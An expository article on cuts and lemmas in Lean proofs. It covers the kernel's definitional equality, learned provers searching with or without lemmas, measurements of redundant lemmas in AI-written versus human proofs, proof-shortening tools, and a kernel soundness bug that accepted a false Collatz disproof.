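A short Lean statement can hide a lot of logic in its definitions. Lean's home page, for example, defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that no smaller number greater than 1 divides. Suppose the goal is that 7 is prime. Its subformulas depend on how many definitions we unfold (k∣7 means that k divides 7):

| Unfolded | Goal | Example of a new subformula |
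|---|---|---|
| nothing | IsPrime(7) | none |
| IsPrime | 1<7 ∧ ∀k (1<k → (k<7 → ¬(k∣7))) | ¬(3∣7) |
| ¬ and ∣ as well | 1<7 ∧ ∀k (1<k → (k<7 → ((∃c 7=k·c) → False))) | 7 = 3·2 |

A proof might first show that 3 doesn't divide 7. This lemma is a subformula of the goal only after we unfold "prime". Two checkers that unfold different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same cut is analytic. The last row also contains an implication that wasn't visible before, because Lean defines ¬A as A→False.

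Unfolding everything would settle the matter but make the test useless. The unfolded goal contains equations, and in Lean we use an equation x = y by applying a rule that turns P(x) into P(y) for any predicate P. As with a Leibniz equation, P can be a constant predicate, so the test would allow any formula.

Unfolding can also take a lot of computation. Lean's tactics have settings called transparency levels that limit it, and the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.31.0 describe a large effort to keep equality checks within these limits. Two months later, the developers restricted the unfolding of a function that converts text to a list of characters. According to the release notes for 4.34.0, unfolding it had led the equality checker deep into the function's internals.

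### What the kernel does instead

Lean's kernel computes the type of a proof term from the types of its parts, then tests whether the result matches the theorem. It does both steps without looking for subformulas or removing lemmas. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, explains both steps in detail.

Three main rules determine a term's type. A variable or library theorem has its declared type. If b has type B whenever x has type A, then `fun x : A => b` has type A→B. If f has type A→B and a has type A, then `f a` has type B.

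Here is how the kernel could check the earlier proof that a ≤ c+1, which uses a ≤ c as a lemma:

| Part of the term | Type |
|---|---|
| `Nat.le_trans hab hbc` | a ≤ c |
| `Nat.le_succ_of_le h`, where h has type a ≤ c | a ≤ c+1 |
| `fun h : a ≤ c => Nat.le_succ_of_le h` | a ≤ c → a ≤ c+1 |
| the function applied to the proof in the first row | a ≤ c+1 |

In the last row, the kernel must check that the function takes a proof of the statement proved in the first row. A sequent checker makes the same comparison for a cut. The rule is correct for any lemma, so the kernel does not need to eliminate the cut.

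The kernel can accept the looping proof in the same way. The term δ has type T→T and ω has type T, so δ ω has type T. The kernel can check this without reducing δ ω.

Types often match without looking identical. For instance, the number after c can appear as c+1 or as succ c. The kernel therefore tests for definitional equality, meaning that two expressions agree after it unfolds definitions and carries out calculations. It also counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

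Lean's check for definitional equality can make a certificate much shorter than a sequent proof. The one-word proof `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself, is enough for 123 × 456 = 56,088, because the kernel does the multiplication. But a short term can also make the kernel run a very long calculation, so the polynomial time limit for checking sequent proofs doesn't apply to Lean.

A program can make some of these silent steps explicit. Vaishnav (2025), in the *Lean4Less discussion thread*, describes one that rewrites Lean proofs so that they no longer rely on certain definitional equalities. Proof irrelevance, for example, becomes an axiom that the proof must cite.

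Definitional equality has been a weak point of Lean's theory. Abel and Coquand cite Carneiro's proof that no program can decide it in every case. The kernel has therefore had to use an approximation that may reject a correct term. The approximation was not transitive, so the kernel could accept x = y and y = z but reject x = z.

Slides by Vaishnav (2025) show how this can happen. Suppose a proposition has one basic proof, `mk`, and a function f returns "true" for `mk`. Let k be any proof of the same proposition. Then f(k) equals f(mk) by proof irrelevance, and f(mk) equals "true" by calculation. But a program that compares f(k) directly with "true" may miss the intermediate step f(mk). Lean's kernel handles this case with a special rule that replaces k with `mk`. The same rule, applied to equations, lets `cast` ignore the proof e, which makes the loop possible.

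This may have changed. On 3 December 2026, a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reported, with some hedging, that Lean's latest test version has "a decidable, transitive definitional equality algorithm". Such an algorithm would always give an answer, but that would not mean every proof has a normal form. Abel and Coquand had already asked whether equality could be decidable even though some proofs reduce forever. They thought it possible because a checker treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it never needs to normalize them.

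## Do learned provers search better with cuts or without them?

A learned prover that searches without cuts chooses each step from a short list, but the proof may be very long. Cuts can make the proof much shorter, but the prover has to come up with lemmas that the goal may not contain. Lean's kernel accepts both kinds of proof, so the choice mainly affects the search. Experiments support both approaches, though on different kinds of problem.

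### Choosing from a short list

Without cut, a prover working upwards from the pump example's sequent, p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r, has only two formulas to take apart, p→q and q→r. With analytic cuts, it could also try any of the sequent's five subformulas as a lemma, and with unrestricted cuts it could try any formula. *New Proofs of Weak Normalization for Propositional Logic* (2026) gives the narrower choice without cut as a reason for wanting cut-free proofs.

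A short list of options suits machine learning because the model only has to rank them. Researchers have tried this mostly with connection provers, which refute a set of clauses by matching each literal with an opposite one. These provers leave each variable open until a match determines it, so they don't have to guess terms. The options at each step are therefore the clauses that contain a matching literal and any matching literals already on the branch.

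The connection prover leanCoP tries clauses in the order in which the problem lists them. Färber and colleagues describe FEMaLeCoP, a version from 2015 that learns a better order from earlier proofs. It records which clauses helped to close which branches, and it describes each branch by the symbols on it. Suppose that two clauses match on a branch with the symbols for "prime" and "divides", and that the records show:

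| | Times useful | Share with "prime" | Share with "divides" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clause 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The prover tries clause 2 first, although clause 1 has been useful more often overall. The actual formula also gives more weight to rare symbols and to symbols recently added to the branch.

With 60 seconds per problem, leanCoP proved 574 of 2,078 problems from the Mizar library of formal mathematics. FEMaLeCoP learned from those proofs and then proved 640 of the same problems, even though ranking possible proof steps reduced its speed by about 40%. It proved 90 problems that leanCoP had missed and failed on 24 that leanCoP had proved. The 90 new proofs are better evidence of learning than the other 550, because the training data already contained proofs of those 550 problems.

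Piotrowski and Urban (2019), in *Guiding Inferences in Connection Tableau by Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to make the same choice, using 13,822 leanCoP proofs. In 64% of cases, the network, given the literals on a branch, picked a clause that a known proof used at that point. In another experiment, the network had to write the next literal, using any of 6,442 symbols, and succeeded in only 8% of cases. Many of the longer literals it wrote were not well formed. Modern language models write formulas far better, but the gap between the two results shows how much easier it is to choose a formula than to compose one.

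In *Imitation Learning for Connection-Tableau Construction*, Rømming, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) use finished proofs to train a graph neural network, a model whose input is a set of linked objects, here the parts of an unfinished proof. They rebuild each proof from the beginning, record the correct step at each point and discard the dead ends. A model trained only on correct steps has no guidance after its first mistake, so they train in rounds and add the proofs that the current model finds to the training data.

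Within a fixed number of steps, the learned provers solved up to 46% more problems than leanCoP, and they found proofs in about a tenth as many steps. This comparison leaves out the time the network needs for each step. leanCoP's search strategy is also simple, which accounts for part of the room for improvement. *Reset Early, Reset Often, Eliminate Models* (2026) describes a connection prover that abandons unproductive tableaux and starts new ones, while a SAT solver keeps the clauses collected so far. This prover solved 18% more problems than a comparable one that also uses a SAT solver but backtracks instead.

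Connection provers also have a modest substitute for lemmas. Given the clauses p∨q, p∨¬q, ¬p∨r and ¬p∨¬r, the basic calculus has to refute p twice. A rule called factorization lets the prover close the second p by reusing the first refutation. This saves as much work as a cut on p would, but the prover doesn't have to guess a lemma, because it reuses only goals it has already encountered.

### Language models trained on propositional proofs

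An, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Failure*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on cut-free search in intuitionistic propositional logic. They generated random theorems with 16 connectives each and proved them with a focused search, which alternates between forced steps and choices. The model learned from about 110,000 of these theorems and had only about 20 tactics to choose from at any point in a proof.

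The training proofs included wrong turns. To prove p→(p∨q), for example, a search might assume p, try to prove q, get stuck, and go back to prove p instead. The training text contained the whole detour, along with an instruction to return to the earlier step. An and colleagues then tested several versions on 1,000 theorems whose proofs were longer than those in the training data:

| What the model learned | Who handles backtracking | Theorems proved |
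|---|---|---|
| correct steps only | nobody | 59.3% |
| correct steps and instructions to go back | the model | 75.6% |
| correct steps, wrong turns and instructions to go back | the model | 88.7% |
| correct steps only | a separate search program | 88.4% |

The jump from 59.3% to 88.7% is less striking in light of the last row, where a model that had never seen a failed attempt did almost as well when an ordinary program did the backtracking. That model sent 72% more tactics to Lean, so learning from failures mainly reduced the number of tactics Lean had to check. Dyckhoff's calculus can decide all these theorems without any learning, so the experiment is evidence about training methods, not about which theorems programs can prove.

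Long cut-free proofs cause more trouble. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, used a focused search to build a collection of 23 million propositional statements with Lean proofs. They taught some models to write a proof before judging whether a statement is true, and others to answer at once. All the models trained on statements with shorter proofs and were tested on statements with longer ones.

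Writing a proof first usually helped on collections of varied formulas, but it lowered accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points on variants of the pigeonhole principle. On such deep problems, the models often didn't finish their proofs. Tong and colleagues scored the final answers, and a separate check of the proofs found that some correct answers lacked a valid proof.

Cut-free proofs of the pigeonhole principle are exponentially long, so the result fits the idea that such proofs can become too long for a model to follow. But the experiment did not include the much shorter proofs with counting lemmas, so we can't tell how much the lemmas would have helped.

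### Inventing a formula

A prover that uses cuts has no complete list of lemmas to rank, so a language model, which can write any formula, has an advantage here over a system that can only rank options.

In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) tested language models on proofs whose only rule is modus ponens. To prove r by working backwards, a prover has to find a formula f and prove both f and f→r. After training on 9,000 artificial proofs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 98% of the problems whose proof trees were seven levels deep. GPT-4o, which saw only a few examples, solved 70%. Accuracy fell as the proofs became deeper.

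Finding f was often easier than finding a lemma in real mathematics usually is. Xia and colleagues' program creates each problem by building a proof backwards from a random goal, and any formula it leaves unproved becomes an assumption. If it leaves f→r unproved, for example, the model can read f off the list of assumptions.

### What subgoals and lemma libraries add

In ordinary tactic search, a model proposes a tactic for the current goal, and Lean applies it and returns the goals that remain. Many newer systems write a sketch first. For the earlier theorem about a ≤ c+1, a sketch could look like this:

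```
example (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 :=
  have h : a ≤ c := sorry
  Nat.le_succ_of_le h
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It lets Lean check that the theorem follows from a ≤ c before anyone has proved a ≤ c. In terms of the cut rule, this checks the branch that uses the lemma. The check exposes a lemma that doesn't help, but not one that is false. The system then treats a ≤ c as a new goal.

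Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, compare their own system with several others that divide up the work:

- DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes whole proofs after reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, that teaches it to break theorems into subgoals.
- Hilbert splits a hard theorem into subgoals, splits these again if necessary, and uses error messages to correct its attempts.
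- Seed-Prover collects the conjectures it has proved while working on a problem and selects from them by difficulty and relevance. It does not keep them for the next problem.
- DreamProver builds a library of lemmas from training problems and uses it on new ones.

DreamProver alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, it proves training theorems and splits the difficult ones into smaller theorems. In the "sleep" phase, it groups these smaller theorems by meaning and uses a language model to propose more general lemmas that would help prove each group. It keeps the lemmas it can prove and drops those it rarely uses, so the library stays below 100 lemmas.

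The three systems below all used GPT-5.3-Codex, a general model that newer ones have since overtaken. Hilbert also used a specialised prover.

| System | Inequalities (154) | Number theory (106) | Combinatorics (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, 32 attempts | 56 | 15 | 12 |
| Hilbert | 89 | 16 | 17 |
| DreamProver | 104 | 37 | 26 |

DreamProver also produced about half as much text as Hilbert on these problems, not counting the effort of building the library. It helped in areas that Lean's main library does not cover, too. DreamProver solved seven of 19 Olympiad geometry problems, while the model alone solved none.

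To find out how much of this came from the lemmas, Zhang and colleagues changed or removed the library and repeated the test on inequalities:

| Library | Problems solved out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Full library | 104 |
| Built in a single pass | 76 |
| Built in a single pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| Lemmas retrieved by similarity, as in the older system LEGO-Prover | 61 |
| None | 55 |

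Without a library, DreamProver could still split theorems into subgoals, but it solved about as many problems as the model alone. The library accounts for nearly all of its advantage in this test. Hilbert reached 89 without a permanent library, so splitting can also work well without one, at least with more levels of subgoals and a specialised prover.

Without grouping, the library was no better than none, because it grew so large that the prover had difficulty finding useful lemmas in it. LEGO-Prover had a similar weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later analysis found no clear evidence that it reused its lemmas effectively or gained from them with equal compute. DreamProver's small library restores some of the advantage of cut-free search, because the model again has a short list to choose from.

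### Two students with the same teacher

None of these experiments trains one model on the same theorems both with and without cuts. Sonoda and colleagues make this comparison mathematically. In their setting, a "student" model learns to imitate the choices of a "teacher", a prover that has found many proofs.

Both students receive the teacher's proofs with every lemma copied out wherever the proof uses it. The flat student learns to reproduce these long proofs step by step. The hierarchical student tries to identify which parts were copies of the same lemma. Given a new theorem, it predicts a plan of lemmas, proves each one once and reuses the result.

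At every decision, a student ranks the options and keeps the best k. For theorems of the kind that the teacher can prove, the flat student's average probability of success is at least

1 − L(η + c·eᵖ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | the average number of decisions in the teacher's proofs |
| η | the average probability that the teacher makes a choice outside its own k most likely ones |
| e | the average gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they agree |
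| p | a number between 0 and 1, which is larger if the teacher's kth and (k+1)th options are seldom close in probability |
| c | a constant that depends on how often those two options are close |

If the student's lists contain the teacher's choice at every decision, the search finds a proof. The chance that the teacher's choice is missing from any given list is at most η + c·eᵖ, so the chance that it is missing from at least one list over L decisions is at most L(η + c·eᵖ).

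An experiment in *SCOPE* (2026) shows how quickly small errors can add up. A model with 135 million parameters correctly predicted 96.4% of the tokens (short pieces of text) in examples like those in its training data, but none of its 218 attempts to write long proofs by itself passed the checker. If each token independently had a 96.4% chance of being correct, a 100-token proof would be entirely correct about 2.5% of the time.

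The bound for the hierarchical student has the same form but counts the student's L_hi decisions about lemmas separately from its L_lo decisions inside their proofs. We must also subtract the probability that the student's plan lacks something the teacher's proof needs.

### Ten decisions or thirty-one

Sonoda and colleagues illustrate the difference with the goal (B∧B)∧(B∧B), where the assumptions are A and a chain of seven implications leading from A to B.

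The hierarchical student proves B once, which takes 7 decisions. It needs 3 more to complete the three parts of its plan (B, B∧B and the goal), so L_hier = L_hi + L_lo = 3 + 7 = 10. The flat student proves B four times and combines the results in 3 steps, so L_flat = 4 × 7 + 3 = 31.

If each decision has a 1% chance of leaving out the teacher's choice, the bound guarantees the flat student a success rate of at least 69%. The hierarchical student is guaranteed at least 90%, minus the chance of a bad plan. If we double the goal ten times instead of twice, the hierarchical student needs 18 decisions and the flat student needs 8,191. The flat bound is then far below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

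We can also ask how many example proofs are enough to reach a given success rate. Let N be the number of examples, and suppose that the error e shrinks at least as fast as a constant times N^(−γ), where a larger γ means faster learning. If p and γ are the same for both students and the constants are similar, the flat student's sufficient number of examples is larger by a factor of about

(L_flat / L_hier)^(1/(pγ)).

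With p = γ = ½, the exponent is 4, so the factor is 3.1⁴, or about 92, for the small goal and about 43 billion for the goal with ten doublings. Slower learning widens the gap. With γ = ¼, the factor for the small goal is about 8,500.

This calculation assumes that η is small enough for training to make up the difference. More examples can reduce e, but η depends on how predictable the teacher is. For the goal with ten doublings, the flat student's η must be at most about 0.0006% to meet the theorem's conditions for a 90% success rate.

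### When guessing a lemma pays off

Lemmas can also make search harder by raising η. Sonoda and colleagues expect η to be large when many next steps look equally plausible, such as when inventing a lemma. A hierarchical student therefore makes fewer decisions, but some may be much harder.

In the small example, the flat student's total risk is at most 31%. The hierarchical student's seven ordinary decisions contribute 7%, which leaves 24% for its three lemma decisions and the risk of a bad plan. If the plan is always good, each lemma decision can have a risk of up to 8%, eight times that of an ordinary step, before the hierarchical student loses its advantage. In longer proofs with more repetition, guessing lemmas can be worthwhile at even higher risk.

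The factors of 92 and 43 billion come from comparing upper bounds on the number of examples each student needs. The flat student might succeed with far fewer examples than its bound, so the theorem does not show that it needs 92 times or 43 billion times as many. To draw conclusions about the actual numbers, Sonoda and colleagues need further assumptions, including that a prover that misses the teacher's step seldom finds another proof.

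The flat student also treats two copies of the same goal as different because they occur in different places. A learner that recognised the repetition could prove B once and use the result four times, much as a connection prover does with factorization. It would avoid the exponential gap in this example without inventing a lemma.

When repeated goals contain different terms, as in the proof of P(2³⁰), recognising the repetition is not enough, and a prover needs a general statement such as ∀x (P(x)→P(x+2)) to cover all the cases. DreamProver's "sleep" phase looks for lemmas of this kind, which fit a whole group of similar theorems.

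## What do the lemmas in AI-written proofs accomplish?

AI-written Lean proofs contain more lemmas than human-written ones, but most of these lemmas do not shorten the proof. Aryal measured this by comparing each proof with a version without lemmas.

The main sample consists of 96 projects, chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library, with about 36,000 theorems. Three smaller collections come from other AI systems:

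- a proof about the densest packing of spheres, by Gauss
- solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, by AxiomProver
- solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), by Aristotle

The human-written proofs come mostly from mathlib, Lean's main library. Its contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them, so Aryal added two human research projects, one about Fourier series and the other about turning a sphere inside out. Like OpenAI's, each aims at a particular result.

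Aryal compiled everything with the same version of Lean and measured the proof terms. The source text would have been a poor basis for comparison, because the names of theorems and variables accounted for 76% of the difference between OpenAI's text and mathlib's, as measured with a simple language model.

### When a lemma saves space

Aryal calls a lemma dead if the proof never uses it, linear if the proof uses it once, and shared if the proof uses it more than once. Only a shared lemma can save space, and it doesn't always do so. Suppose a lemma's proof has p steps and the rest of the proof uses the lemma u times. With the lemma, this takes p + u + 1 steps: the lemma's proof, one step for each use of its name, and one to introduce it. Without the lemma, it takes u × p steps. The lemma therefore saves space only if

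(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

If the lemma's proof has three steps, using the lemma twice saves no steps, because the versions with and without it both take six. Using it three times reduces nine steps to seven.

For every proof, Aryal calculates three sizes: the proof as written, the cut-free proof, and the best arrangement, which keeps only the lemmas that save space. Three measures compare them:

| Measure | Definition | What it tells us |
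|---|---|---|
| κ (kappa) | log₂(cut-free ÷ written) | how much the lemmas save overall |
| χ (chi) | log₂(cut-free ÷ best) | how much the useful lemmas save |
| ρ (rho) | log₂(written ÷ best) | how much the other lemmas cost |

The unit is the bit, and one bit means a factor of two. It follows from the definitions that κ = χ − ρ.

We can try this on the earlier proof that a ≤ c+1, leaving the numbers a, b and c out of the count. The lemma a ≤ c has a three-step proof, which consists of the transitivity theorem and the two assumptions. The `have`, the name h and the other library theorem bring the total to six. The cut-free version has only four steps, so the lemma makes the proof longer. The table compares it with two invented proofs:

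| Proof | Written | Cut-free | Best | κ | χ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ c+1, with the lemma a ≤ c | 6 | 4 | 4 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| a 20-step lemma with four uses, and 10 other steps | 35 | 90 | 35 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 |
| the same, plus a lemma with one use | 37 | 90 | 35 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 0.08 |

### Many lemmas with one use

These are the results for proofs of at least ten steps:

| Collection | Number of proofs | Have a cut | Linear cuts | Shared cuts | Larger with cuts than without |
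|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 74% | 25% | 13% |
| Human research | 3,195 | 33% | 77% | 22% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 82% | 16% | 40% |
| Sphere packing | 3,553 | 54% | 88% | 9% | 50% |
| Putnam | 353 | 73% | 86% | 10% | 67% |
| IMO | 29 | 69% | 86% | 12% | 55% |

The gap between 13% and 40% in the last column exists mostly because OpenAI's proofs contain lemmas more often. Among proofs with at least one lemma, about 76% of mathlib's and 85% of OpenAI's are larger with their lemmas than without them. Human authors also state many lemmas they use only once.

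The wasted space is small. The average ρ is 0.071 bits for OpenAI and 0.015 for mathlib, so a typical OpenAI proof is about 5% larger than its best arrangement, and a typical mathlib proof about 1% larger. The difference is consistent, though. A random OpenAI project has a higher ρ than a random mathlib project 95% of the time, and a higher ρ than a random human research project 85% of the time.

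A lemma used only once can still be worthwhile. It may help a reader follow the argument, and provers that split a theorem into subgoals naturally produce such lemmas. Aryal's measures don't capture these benefits.

### Repetition without a lemma

The measure χ covers only lemmas that the author stated, so it is 0 if the author instead writes out the same 20-step argument four times. Aryal therefore also searches each cut-free proof for repeated pieces and calculates how much space it would save to name every piece worth naming. In the 90-step example, this is 1.36 bits. The author gets all of that saving by stating the lemma and none of it by copying out the argument.

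Across all proofs, lemmas achieve 73% of the available saving in mathlib, 61% in human research code, and 31% in OpenAI's library. OpenAI's useful lemmas save slightly more per proof than mathlib's (0.035 bits against 0.029), but its percentage is lower because the available saving per proof is about three times as large (0.115 bits against 0.039).

Part of this repetition comes from automated tactics. For example, `omega`, which decides statements about whole numbers, writes a justification of its answer into the proof term. Such justifications often repeat themselves, and the author can't insert a lemma into them. OpenAI's proofs call automation in 21% of cases and mathlib's in 4%. Among proofs that call none, the gap is smaller:

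| | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The evidence that OpenAI's proofs lack useful lemmas is weaker than the evidence that they contain useless ones. Without automation, a random OpenAI project realizes a smaller share of its available saving than a random mathlib project only 64% of the time, but it still has a higher ρ 94% of the time.

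Some Mathlib proofs could also be much shorter. One of them calculates that the Cartan matrix of E₈ has determinant 1. Its cut-free form has 561,653 steps, and the author's lemmas don't reduce that number. Naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052.

### How close real proofs come to the worst case

Some mathlib proofs would grow by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ if written in tree form. These proofs contain hundreds of nested lemmas, but they are rare. In every collection, the useful lemmas halve the size of the cut-free proof in at most 2.3% of cases.

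Nesting alone does not produce the towers of exponentials in Statman's and Orevkov's examples. In Lean, a lemma can cause growth beyond a single exponential only if it contains an implication, because removing it may create new cuts. This happened in 0.8% of mathlib's proofs and 1.9% of OpenAI's. Mathlib proofs that share lemmas with implications also have less repetition to remove than proofs that share only simpler ones, so Aryal suggests that authors use these lemmas for abstraction rather than to save space.

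If a certificate format banned lemmas inside proofs, most of these proofs would therefore stay about the same length or get slightly shorter, but a few would become impossible to write out in tree form.

Aryal removes only the lemmas stated inside a proof, so this does not show that the proofs could do without lemmas altogether. In the proof of a ≤ c+1, the transitivity theorem `Nat.le_trans` still counts as one step, although it has its own proof in the library. A cut-free proof in Gentzen's sense would have to include that proof or list the theorem as an assumption.

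Aryal also removed the lemmas that each project proves for itself, while keeping theorems from elsewhere. This roughly doubled the size of the median mathlib project and nearly tripled that of the median OpenAI project. The difference between the two libraries was no longer statistically significant when the sample grew from 67 to 94 OpenAI projects.

### What the comparison can't settle

The version of Lean that Aryal used did not compile the proofs of 20% of the sphere-packing theorems, 11% of the Putnam theorems, 67% of the IMO theorems, and 222 of the 4,898 theorems in the human project on Fourier series. Longer proofs failed more often, so the surviving samples contain too many short ones. The human research sample is also small, with 11 compiled projects from two efforts.

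The libraries also cover different mathematics. This matters most where Aryal compares how often each kind of proof step occurs, ignoring names. OpenAI's mix of steps is 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as a random sample of mathlib is from the rest of mathlib, and 3.7 times as far if each call to automation counts as one step. Aryal did not compare projects within the same subject here, so some of the remaining difference may reflect the choice of topics.

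Finally, the search finds only identical repeated pieces and would miss a general lemma such as ∀x (P(x)→P(x+2)), which replaces several arguments about different numbers. Mathematicians' lemmas are often of this kind, so the available savings may be larger than these figures.

The measurements could be checked against mathematical theorems. One theorem limits which lemmas can create new cuts, and at first more than half of the relevant mathlib proofs seemed to violate it. This was because Aryal's program did not unfold definitions, so it did not detect the implications inside them. After several corrections, every proof was consistent with the theorem.

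### Finding the missing lemmas

Cut introduction reverses cut elimination by starting from a cut-free proof and looking for lemmas that would shorten it. The method in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* can find general lemmas. Suppose a cut-free proof derives P(8) from P(0) and ∀x (P(x)→P(x+1)) by applying the second assumption to each number from 0 to 7. The method then works as follows:

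1. Collect the terms that the proof substitutes for x, here the numbers from 0 to 7.
2. Look for a shorter description of them. Each of the eight numbers is a sum of three parts, where one part is 0 or 1, another is 0 or 2, and another is 0 or 4. This description lists only six numbers.
3. Use the description to determine where the new proof will apply its lemmas, and find formulas that make these steps work. Such formulas always exist, but they may be long.
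4. Simplify the formulas. For example, P(x)→P(x+1) and P(x+1)→P(x+2) combine into P(x)→P(x+2), which replaces them both.
5. Build a proof with the resulting lemmas, ∀x (P(x)→P(x+2)) and ∀x (P(x)→P(x+4)).

The new proof substitutes terms for quantified variables six times instead of eight. For P(2³⁰), the number of substitutions would fall from more than a billion to 60. But the method takes the cut-free proof as its input, so it doesn't work when that proof is too long to write down.

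*Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to equations and to lemmas with several variables, and tested it on proofs by Prover9. Of 6,341 proofs, 2,849 were usable and applied some quantified formula more than once. With a limit of one minute per proof, the program reduced the number of quantifier steps in 19% of these. For 49%, it showed that no single lemma of the form "for all x, y, …" could reduce that number while producing the same terms when eliminated. It often ran out of time on proofs with more than about 50 terms.

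This version introduces one lemma at a time, and the lemma can't contain "there is". *The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction* (2016) studies lemmas that combine "for all" with "there is", which can express more. Reversing growth faster than a single exponential requires such alternating quantifiers.

Lemmas can also come from a whole collection of proofs. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) stores a large set of proofs in shared form and looks for the pieces that save the most space when shared. It then gives automatic provers extra axioms, namely the theorems that these pieces prove.

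### Shortening AI-written proofs

Other tools work directly on the text of Lean proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs. An ordinary program first removes commands that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean checks them, and the process repeats from the shortest correct one.

After eight rounds and more than 2,400 proposals per proof, the results on proofs by the AI system Goedel-Prover-V2 were:

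| Problems | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (school competitions) | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (university competition) | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 57.2% |

Average proof length fell by 78% and 45%. The average percentage reduction per proof was higher because short proofs shrank by the largest percentages. With far more proposals, the tool also shortened four IMO proofs written by Seed-Prover by 44% to 54%.

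These figures measure the length of the proof text, while Aryal counts steps in the proof term. A short command can require a lot of computation in Lean, so a proof with shorter text isn't always easier to check. Gu and colleagues found that 28% of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast after shortening, but some became much slower, usually because a short brute-force command had replaced a longer but more efficient argument. These slowdowns disappeared on miniF2F when the tool minimized a measure of computing effort instead of length.

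Bourigault's (2026) *LeanPolish* gives a better view of what can be removed by trying a fixed list of small edits and keeping those that Lean accepts. Of 33,286 distinct edits, 51.6% deleted unused or ineffective material and 47.6% replaced one command with a shorter one. Only 0.8% merged repeated facts, even though the tool can merge facts that differ slightly by turning the differences into variables. This fits Aryal's finding that useless lemmas are a more consistent problem than missing ones, although the tool looks for repetition only among lemmas already stated in the same proof.

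One pass of LeanPolish removed 19.7% of the text from AI-written miniF2F proofs but only 0.27% from a large part of mathlib. Repeating it until nothing changed raised the miniF2F figure to 27.5%. Bourigault also found that, when neural editors were tested on complete proofs, a model given only a few examples often did as well as one trained on LeanPolish's edits. Training helped more with rewriting whole proofs, where it raised the reduction on 19 PutnamBench proofs from 2.8% to 5.5%.

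### Adding better lemmas

A shorter proof is not always easier to read or reuse. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, therefore use AI agents to add general lemmas to finished proofs. The agents work in four phases:

1. They select meaningful parts of the proof and turn them into separate theorems.
2. They group similar theorems and design more general lemmas to cover them.
3. They prove these lemmas, using the original proof as a guide.
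4. They rewrite the original proof to use the new lemmas and delete the temporary theorems.

For example, a proof that s∩t = t∩s has to show that everything in s∩t is in t∩s, and the reverse. The two arguments are the same except that s and t are swapped, so one lemma about any two sets covers both. A search for identical pieces of the proof would miss this repetition.

Fu and colleagues compared their system with a version of Claude Code set up for refactoring, using the same underlying model. An AI judge scored the results for structure, quality of the lemmas' statements, choice of tactics, reuse and readability:

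| | Average score, Claude Code | Average score, Proof-Refactor | Words removed, Claude Code | Words removed, Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (96 proofs) | 3.75 | 4.19 | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Putnam 2025 (12 proofs) | 3.96 | 4.27 | 8.3% | 4.5% |

The quality of the lemmas' statements improved most, by 0.68 points on PutnamBench and 0.51 on Putnam 2025. On Putnam 2025, the system with the higher score removed fewer words, so removing more words doesn't always mean higher quality. The scores depend on the judge's preferences. When people reviewed 28 of the problems, they agreed with the judge 75% of the time about which system had done better, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

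## Does a cut-free certificate leave less to trust?

Removing the cuts from a machine-written proof leaves almost as much to trust as before. A reader who accepts such a proof relies on the checker, the axioms, the definitions and the formal statement of the theorem. Using a small cut-free calculus can prevent some bugs in the checker, though mostly because the calculus is small. Cut-free proofs also have an advantage with axioms, but only in theories of arithmetic too weak for most mathematics. They don't protect against a wrong definition or statement.

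### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

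*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the cause was a programming mistake in the kernel. The kernel has to check every part of a new data type's declaration, but for certain complicated types it left one part unchecked. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a proof of False, from which anything follows. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later.

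The part of Lean that processes users' text would have caught the nonsensical expression, but a program can bypass it and send declarations directly to the kernel. When some people suggested closing this route, De Moura replied that an attacker could also write compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself.

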